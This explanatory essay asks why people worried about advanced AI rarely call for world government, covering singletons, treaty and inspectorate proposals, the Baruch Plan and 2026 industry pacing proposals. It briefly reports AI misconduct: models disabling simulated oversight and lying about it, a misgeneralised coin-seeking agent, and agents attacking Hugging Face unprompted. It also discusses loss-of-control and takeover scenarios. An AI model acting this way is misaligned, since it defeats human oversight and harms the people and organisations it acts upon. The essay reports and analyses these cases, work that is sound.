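# Why technologists and futurists often reject world government as a response to advanced AI risk

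## What is being rejected, and why is that puzzling?

World government means one political authority over all humankind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts how emperors and popes have wanted it and philosophers have drawn up plans for it since ancient times. Nobody has ever established it. In the twentieth century, its advocates' most urgent argument was about weapons, which had become so destructive that a world of separate armies seemed a constant threat to everyone.

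Advanced artificial intelligence appears to revive that argument. Many of the researchers, philosophers and company founders who think AI could end civilisation or permanently damage it also say the danger is global and competition makes it worse. Comparatively few of them call for a world government. For years most worked on other responses, above all the engineering problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

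### Why some researchers expect advanced AI to be dangerous

The fears mainly concern systems more capable than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its glossary as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could do AI research and so speed up its own improvement, a process they call an intelligence explosion.

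One fear is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report names three conditions for this. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have enough access to cause harm. The tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but differed from the one its designers intended. The same kind of error could cause harm in a system that can evade oversight. Technical alignment is research on preventing such mismatches, so that AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their designers intend. In laboratory tests, models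 told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe outcomes are. Some take human extinction seriously as a possibility, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. The report's experts, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) reports early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". It also describes a slower form of loss of control, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

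People can misuse an AI system even when it does exactly what they ask. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 altered a system for designing non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. Making a working weapon takes more than a list of candidate molecules, and it is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold people back. Even so, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

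Competition also encourages companies and governments to race. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and a government that slows its own companies may fall behind another country. This is a coordination problem, because each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them find worse than if they had all been careful. Suppose two developers can each be careful or rush, and we score the outcomes with invented numbers, where higher is better. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 2, because the risk of disaster is greater. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. Each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so both rush and get 2 instead of 3.

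Suppose an outside party can impose a penalty of 2 on anyone who rushes. If the other developer is careful, rushing now yields 2 and being careful yields 3. If the other developer rushes, rushing yields 0 and being careful yields 1. Both developers therefore prefer to be careful, and much of the case for a global authority rests on this change in incentives. In this example, the outside party needs power over only one kind of conduct.

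### The singleton, and why it is wider than a world government

Debates about AI and world order often use the term "singleton", which is more abstract than "government". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

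A democratic world republic could meet this definition, as could a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no central office. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as the "agency". A moral code that rewarded its followers and spread until everyone had reason to obey it would qualify too. Much of this debate takes place on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, whose entry on the term sets a looser requirement that humanity behave roughly like one coherent agent.

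A singleton need not be oppressive or even noticeable. It could contain many independent groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might handle only a few background tasks, such as security. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one, but he listed both advantages and drawbacks and did not recommend every form.

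A world government is also not necessarily a singleton. It would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. By the same definition, a world government too weak to put down a rebellious province would not be one either, because it could not secure its own supremacy. So someone may reject world government and still expect, or hope for, a singleton of another kind, such as a well-aligned superintelligence that keeps the peace. The opposite of a singleton in this debate is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest.

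### A ladder of options

People often use the term "global governance" for several different arrangements that fall between leaving developers alone and founding a world state. These arrangements differ most in what they could force an unwilling state to do.

| Arrangement | What it could compel a state to do | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Nothing | Freedom to ignore them |
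| Limited treaty | Keep a promise on one matter, or face the agreed penalties | The choice to stay out, and usually a right to leave |
| International agency with inspectors | Admit inspectors and show records, within the agency's mandate | Control of its territory; punishment falls to other states |
| Court with binding jurisdiction | Answer a complaint and accept the ruling as law | Its own police and army |
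| Joint AGI project | As a member, follow the project's rules and perhaps give up rival work | As a non-member, full legal independence |
| World state | Obey any law that the world state makes | Whatever the world state leaves to it |

Most current AI governance involves little or no compulsion. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such practices remain largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, modeled on the UN's climate panel, which would assess the science and try to build agreement on it but would not compel anyone to act.

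A limited treaty is an agreement among sovereign states on one matter, such as a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. It can provide for inspections and penalties, but it gives no one a general power to govern. The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have promised not to acquire such weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they keep nuclear material to peaceful uses. The inspectors cannot arrest anyone or close a plant, so they report what they find and other states decide what to do. A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice. Because the rule and the inspectorate are different institutions, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats their AI versions as separate proposals. The survey *The Nuclear Analogy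 in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that the idea of an "IAEA for AI" is common but much criticised. Many scholars think that copying any single existing body would be a mistake, and some expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions.

A world court here means a standing tribunal whose rulings on AI development would bind states. The International Court of Justice falls short of this because it can hear a dispute only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where five states, including the United States and China, hold a veto. Those two together produced nearly 89 per cent of the AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI counted as notable in 2024. A court for AI would therefore need either some other means of enforcement or the goodwill of the United States and China, the states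 it would most need to restrain.

The joint AGI project doesn't fit neatly on the ladder. It is popularly called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of very large machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a modest version, which would supply computing power to researchers, from an ambitious one, which would train the most advanced models itself. Gathering the work in one institution might make it easier to keep safe and secure, but the project would legally bind only its members.

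A joint project to build AGI could have much more power than its charter suggests. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The project's governing board would decide what the AGI is aligned to. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project would have superintelligence before anyone else, and with it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. It could then disarm other powers or stop them from building their own superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* cautions that the ability to destroy the world may fall well short of the ability to dominate it. Other countries would find a consortium of governments harder to check than a single government, because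 it would have more military and economic power and might include the entire supply chain for advanced chips. All this depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is, which nobody knows, and the Forethought note is a work in progress. Even so, the possibility means that a modest charter is not enough reason for someone who objects to world government to accept a joint project.

The most centralised form of world government is a world state, which the political scientist Alexander Wendt called "inevitable" in 2003. He meant a state with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of force. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically no one in the debates it covers, in international relations theory and liberal philosophy, endorses a world government modelled on a coercive, centralised state. Technologists who don't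 call for one are therefore taking a position that is common among academics.

### The puzzle as an argument

Those scholars, however, did not in general start from the beliefs about AI that make the reluctance of technologists surprising. Put as an argument, the beliefs run like this:

1. Advanced AI could do irreversible harm to people everywhere, whichever country builds it.
2. One reckless developer is enough to cause that harm.
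3. Competition rewards recklessness, so developers and states will not all hold back of their own accord.
4. Only an authority over every state can make them all hold back.
5. So the world needs such an authority.

The first premise rests partly on the fact that AI crosses borders. Companies develop a system in one country and deploy it in many others, and a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them. For the second, Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the least cautious research group may decide the outcome for all. Suppose that twenty groups could each release a dangerous system, that each has a 95 per cent chance of rightly deciding not to, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real developers watch and copy one another, so the figure is only an illustration,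 but it shows why good sense among most developers is weak protection. The second premise fits misuse and sudden loss of control better than gradual loss of control, which everyone contributes to a little and no single developer causes. Gradual loss of control can still be a coordination problem, because a country or firm that refused to hand decisions to AI might fall behind those that did.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which advocates of world government hold but people who worry about AI seldom state and often do not hold. The advocacy group CWPS (2025) describes on its blog a growing "risk/control deficit", in which technology keeps multiplying the threats to human survival while nations have never built structures strong and global enough to control them. It says the same reasoning made world government seem urgent from 1914 to 1960. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute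 humanity's survival without a world government to luck, though it might also suggest that treaties and deterrence were sufficient. They cite a Soviet submarine in October 1962 whose captain and political officer had agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. It did not fire because the flotilla's commander happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

Even if the fourth premise is true, the argument supports something stronger than voluntary standards but does not show that a full world government is necessary. An authority that can make every state hold back on AI needs inspectors, penalties and a rule that states cannot leave, but it does not obviously need to levy taxes or run schools.

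People who accept the first three premises can still reject world government for several reasons. Some think it is too dangerous, because an authority strong enough to restrain every state might become tyrannical and impossible to remove, an example of an irreversible outcome known as lock-in. Others think it is infeasible, because powerful states will not give up their independence, or will not do so before dangerous AI systems arrive. Others doubt its competence, since a world government might still regulate AI badly or too late. And some believe they have a better alternative, such as alignment research, a limited treaty, or widespread defensive technology.

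These objections do not combine easily. If politics ever made a world government possible, someone who objects only on grounds of feasibility should welcome it, but someone who fears tyranny should be more alarmed than before. The worse a world government would be at controlling AI, the less plausible it also is as an inescapable tyranny, so someone who raises both objections has to explain how it could fail to control AI yet succeed in imposing such a tyranny.

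## Do people who take AI risk seriously really reject world government?

Few people who take AI risk seriously explicitly reject world government. Most well-known people who warn about advanced AI either want international rules and agencies that stop short of a world government or do not discuss world government. A few favour one in the long run, though hardly anyone campaigns for it. The most direct critics of the idea are not the people most afraid of losing control of AI.

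### Who holds which position

The economist Robin Hanson is one direct opponent of world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has long thought a world government fairly likely eventually, and has long worried that it might rot, "commit civilizational suicide" or forbid people from settling other planets. These dangers seemed remote to him because existing forms of government become less competent and less accountable as they grow, so a world government built from them probably wouldn't last.

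Hanson's newer worry is about futarchy, his proposal that people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to reach them. Futarchy might make a world government competent. If that government's goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it could suppress every rival while humanity dwindled comfortably towards extinction. However, Hanson's views are weak evidence of what people who fear AI think, because in 2008 he argued at length against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who thought a single AI might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

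The investor Peter Thiel is the other prominent opponent. In interviews and lectures in 2025, he granted that AI and other technologies carry real dangers, but said he was more afraid that alarm about them would lead to a one-world state, which he linked to the Antichrist.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no single person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. According to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026), he added that anyone who claimed to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". His objection is to one company or country becoming a singleton, and it doesn't rule out an authority that all states share.

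The largest group of prominent figures, which includes Altman, wants international bodies short of a world government. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, outlined three such bodies in early 2025: a shared research project modelled on CERN, an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, and a kind of technical United Nations in which many countries would have a say in how people use the systems. He did not propose that any of them govern anything besides AI.

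Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) uses this figure to argue for binding rules and "an international enforcement body". In July 2025, Hinton himself suggested a milder measure, an international network of institutes that would study how to keep AI from wanting to take over. He thought that rival countries could share this work without sharing their best models.

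Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, co-chairs the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him telling the Security Council that it faced a threat its members would not choose and that "none can contain alone". He wants governments to set binding international rules, but he denied that companies are trapped in a race, calling it "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If he is right, developers have more room to show restraint despite competition than advocates of a world authority usually assume.

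Other researchers want states to use much more force while remaining separate. David Krueger helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and now thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He founded an organisation called Evitable to end the race to superintelligence. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* describes Krueger's call for enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do. Governments would enforce these limits, above all those of the United States and China, and he suggests the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

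Yudkowsky has moved towards a similar position. In 2008 he preferred technical work that a small group could do without everyone's cooperation. By March 2023, in *Time*, he was calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with states prepared to bomb a data centre that violated it. His proposal would give states drastic powers over one activity, and he presented it as an agreement among them.

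The clearest support for world government among people who write about AI risk is more than a decade old and rather hesitant. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last revised 2016), the researcher Brian Tomasik wrote that global governance "would likely be ideal" in the long run. He reasoned that US states don't race one another for weapons because the national government has a monopoly on military development, and that a world government with the same monopoly would have nobody to race. But he warned against placing all hope in this, and wanted arms control that could work among existing states. Although he thought world government desirable, he suspected that a donation to technical research of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would do more good than one to international cooperation.

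Bostrom predicted in 2005 that a singleton would probably form, but he did not recommend one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he went further, arguing that if certain destructive technologies are possible, civilisation may need far stronger global governance and policing to survive them. This is a conditional case for world government, or something close to it, and he also warned that such powers could be abused. Full, unconditional support comes mostly from organisations such as CWPS, whose members wanted a world government for other reasons before they applied the argument to AI.

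The physicist Mark Gubrud can be quoted as either an opponent or a supporter of world government, so these labels can mislead. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Gubrud called a world government that might turn into a global tyranny undesirable, but he also recommended an integrated security system that would be "in effect a single global regime". Under his proposal, nations would keep their local laws but give up some sovereignty to inspectors.

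It is even harder to interpret the silence of the many researchers who have published for years on AI risk without taking any view on world order. They may lack training in politics or believe it is somebody else's job. Some may have kept quiet on purpose. When Tomasik raised the subject of AI arms races with a friend, the friend objected that publicity could make governments start the race sooner. Tomasik considered promoting international cooperation without explaining why, but concluded that the risk of speaking openly was probably small. If others judged that risk to be large and kept quiet, their published work understates how much they wanted global institutions.

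### What AI companies and their staff have asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI made the most ambitious institutional proposal of any leading company. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their systems. It would address only risks to humanity's survival and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say.

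The three founders also described two ways to slow development. Governments could merge existing efforts into one project, or everyone could agree to limit how much capability grows each year. The founders didn't want to stop superintelligence. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a short letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI research done by AI could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asked only that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

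The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter was not a staff revolt against management.

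The researcher Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced his tally in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The shares are rough because Trask took the workforce sizes from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign may also have agreed with the letter, since many will have had other reasons for not signing.

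The signers disagreed about how global the effort should be. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said it could start with just the United States and China. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the means for an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee hoped for a "Multipolar galaxy" in which people live alongside many superintelligences. People with such different views could sign because the request was so limited. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought it too limited and accused the signers of "softpedaling" a danger that could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter and would have gone somewhat further, noted that even a request to prepare for coordination drew complaints of "international tyranny".

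Until then, Amodei had described international cooperation mainly as an alliance. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-speaking tree creature, Treebeard. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the essay as Cold War logic, in which like-minded democracies would use supply chains and export controls to isolate themselves from autocracies.

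By September he thought the danger more pressing. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
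2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The essay's plan uses political coordination largely to give technical researchers time. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach anyone much about the risks of later ones. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

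For the third step, Amodei set out four levels of agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, followed by a possible "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The last level would be a full pause, which he considered unlikely because it would be hard to verify. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting advanced chip exports and widen its lead, so that it would have more room to negotiate later. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he asks the country to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time.

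Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the proposal, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their support for the three-part plan doesn't show what each of them thinks about its international part. Outside the industry the reception was poor. President Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude it from global governance.

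On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Their specific requests were narrower than a call for world authority, though *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), a wire report published by ABC News, describes the heads of AI companies pleading with the UN to "set controls" on the technology. Amodei told the council that "no nation can manage this alone", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify them, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said that democratic governments should make the most important decisions and that this would require international cooperation. The reports of his speech do not include a proposal for an agency like the one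 he had described in 2023.

The United States opposed even an agency of that kind. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. At the council, his adviser Michael Kratsios wanted each government to build its own expertise and cooperate only by sharing good practice. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and the French foreign minister asked for an international framework. None of the three countries called for a world government, but the United States was the most hostile to global institutions.

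The most recent company proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, is mainly about national law. It lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

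Anthropic also took some first steps alone. It promised to delay training its next model by at least six weeks and to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the new offer, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver has to stop the car.

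The table sets out how much power over states each text would create.

| Text | New global body | Power over a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post (May 2023) | An inspectorate that could restrict the most advanced projects | The authors name no means of compelling a state |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | None; the signers want governments to prepare tools for later use | None |
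| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | None; agreements between democracies and China | None, apart from pressure such as export controls |
| Amodei's requests to the Security Council (September 2026) | Shared standards and a system for reporting incidents | No enforcer in the reported requests |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) | None; national laws, with US–China cooperation | None |

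Only the inspectorate proposed in 2023 would have had a standing power to restrict AI developers worldwide, and OpenAI's founders expected it to be needed "eventually". The 2026 requests are more urgent and come from more people, but they are for weaker institutions. This may reflect a change of mind or a judgement about what an American administration hostile to global regulation would accept.

Campaigners outside the companies have made bolder demands, but they haven't always been clearer about who should enforce them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and it drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's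 newsletter. The one-sentence statement proposes no institution, so a supporter of world government and a defender of national sovereignty could both sign it.

### What surveys can add

Surveys can reach people who don't make public statements. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters in October 2023 for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. The experts came from around the world and had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years.

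The researchers asked voters and experts who should manage the majority of the risks from advanced AI: the companies developing it, national governments, or "international treaties, intergovernmental organizations, and non-governmental organizations". More than half of each group chose the international answer. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose the companies. Voters were warier than experts of leaving the matter to national governments.

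These results make it hard to claim that AI researchers reject anything global. They are much weaker evidence about world government, which no question covered. The international answer combined a treaty with inspectors, a UN agency and a private charity, so a respondent who wanted nothing stronger than voluntary standards from a charity could have picked it. It also didn't specify whether an international body should be able to overrule a state.

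Another weakness of the expert sample is that only about 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed completed the survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that unusually worried or unusually relaxed people may have been more likely to answer. The survey also sampled AI researchers in general rather than those who fear catastrophe. These experts were keener than the voters to maintain or accelerate the pace of AI, so people can evidently want an international body to manage the risks without wanting AI to slow down.

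In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70 per cent thought that research on AI safety deserved higher priority than it had. This doesn't show that they preferred such research to global regulation, since they weren't asked to choose between the two.

### How much of the effort goes to technical work

The number of people in each line of work is a better guide to priorities, because someone who works full-time on alignment can't also work full-time on diplomacy. Stephen McAleese estimated that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as governance and policy. His September 2025 update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, put the numbers at roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

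On these figures, technical researchers outnumbered the others by three to one in 2022 but by only six to five in 2025. The preference for technical work was real, but it had weakened considerably. The companies' later requests for coordination fit the same trend.

One person compiled the estimates organisation by organisation, and they depend on who counts as a safety researcher. They are also more than a year old, and the field has grown quickly. Their main limitation is that "non-technical" covers everything from lobbying for state laws in the US to studying export controls, so the 500 people include an unknown and perhaps small number who work on international institutions. We also can't tell from the count how many of them have considered a world government.

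Both groups are much smaller than the companies whose products they worry about. LinkedIn listed about 16,000 employees at Anthropic and OpenAI combined in July 2026, including some who do safety research. There may be no detailed plan for a world authority partly because so few people work on AI safety of any kind.

The split in funding between technical and governance work is harder to measure. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It funded governance work through other grants, so that figure doesn't show what share of its budget went to technical research.

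## What is the case for a world authority over advanced AI?

In the 1940s, scientists and public intellectuals argued for a world authority over nuclear weapons, and in 1946 the US government proposed an international body that would own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Writers on AI make the same central argument, that rivals who each act sensibly can still cause a disaster for everyone unless an authority stronger than any of them restrains them.

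### The atomic precedent

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and negotiate over international control, because he expected an arms race after the war. Bohr had discussed atomic matters with Soviet citizens, and Churchill thought he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

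Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing AI. They describe how scientists from the bomb project formed advocacy groups after Hiroshima, raised money and lobbied in Washington. The public admired the scientists, but many officials found them naive, and the diplomat George Kennan reported that they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" in politics.

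Some public figures wanted more than control over one technology. Albert Einstein called for a world government in 1947 and 1948. The State Department joked that the man who had popularised the fourth dimension could think in only two when he considered world government. According to *Wisdom at the Brink* (Bess, 2018), a draft chapter on superintelligent machines, the philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union because he thought American domination preferable to a nuclear holocaust.

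Officials were more interested in an authority over atomic energy alone. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted. The committee assumed that inspection would not be enough, so it wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would also run its own reactors and laboratories and do research, including on weapons. Countries could still operate power stations under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for explosives.

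The planners also wanted the authority to spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that its collapse would not leave one country far ahead of the rest. An AI equivalent might own the largest data centres and the supply of advanced chips, do the most dangerous research itself and license research by others. It would be extremely powerful, but it would have no authority over schools or criminal law.

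Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made the plan tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no state could veto in the Security Council. He left mining and refining to private industry and insisted that the process begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

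The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stockpiles within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would remain.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process with little to lose. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its only atomic advantage and trusted the Soviet Union not to build weapons of its own. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

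Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and trusted each other less every month. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, while the Soviet government hoped to embarrass the Americans and learn about their weapons. Clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have saved the plan.

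The argument over the veto was largely a distraction. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they thought necessary, including by declaring war, regardless of the voting rules. Without the veto, the UN could have voted to punish a great power but would still have lacked the strength to do it. A world authority over AI would face the same difficulty with the United States or China.

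American confidence in its lead was another obstacle. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It needed four. Secrecy rules that Groves enforced kept scientists who knew better from arguing freely. Truman believed Groves, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to a risky one because they expected to stay ahead for decades. This counts against Amodei's hope that a wider American lead in AI would make later negotiation easier, since a country that feels safely ahead may see less reason to bargain.

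AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology was in several ways. Private companies develop it, many countries already use it, and it has much greater economic value than atomic energy had in the 1940s. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI development, and everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, but nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers had more in common and knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946.

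Campaigners have drawn different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when this would be best for humanity, so proposals on AI should make the sacrifice politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The later history of nuclear weapons supports the second reading. Baruch's proposed authority was never created, but the far weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 and still exists.

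Despite that failure, such ideas can win political support. A plan for an international body to own or manage the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry became official American policy less than a year after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think radical proposals can get this far when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. But such support may not last. Several powerful backers of international control favored it only weakly and dropped it when relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

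Humanity's survival also does not show that the authority was unnecessary. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that scholars disagree about how much luck it involved. In 2013, Lundgren estimated from recorded near misses that the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war had been below 50 per cent, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller considered the danger consistently very low.

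### Why two careful governments might still race

Hurried development of advanced AI could itself cause a catastrophe, whereas a nuclear arsenal does most of its damage only if someone uses it. In a note to the same paper, Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

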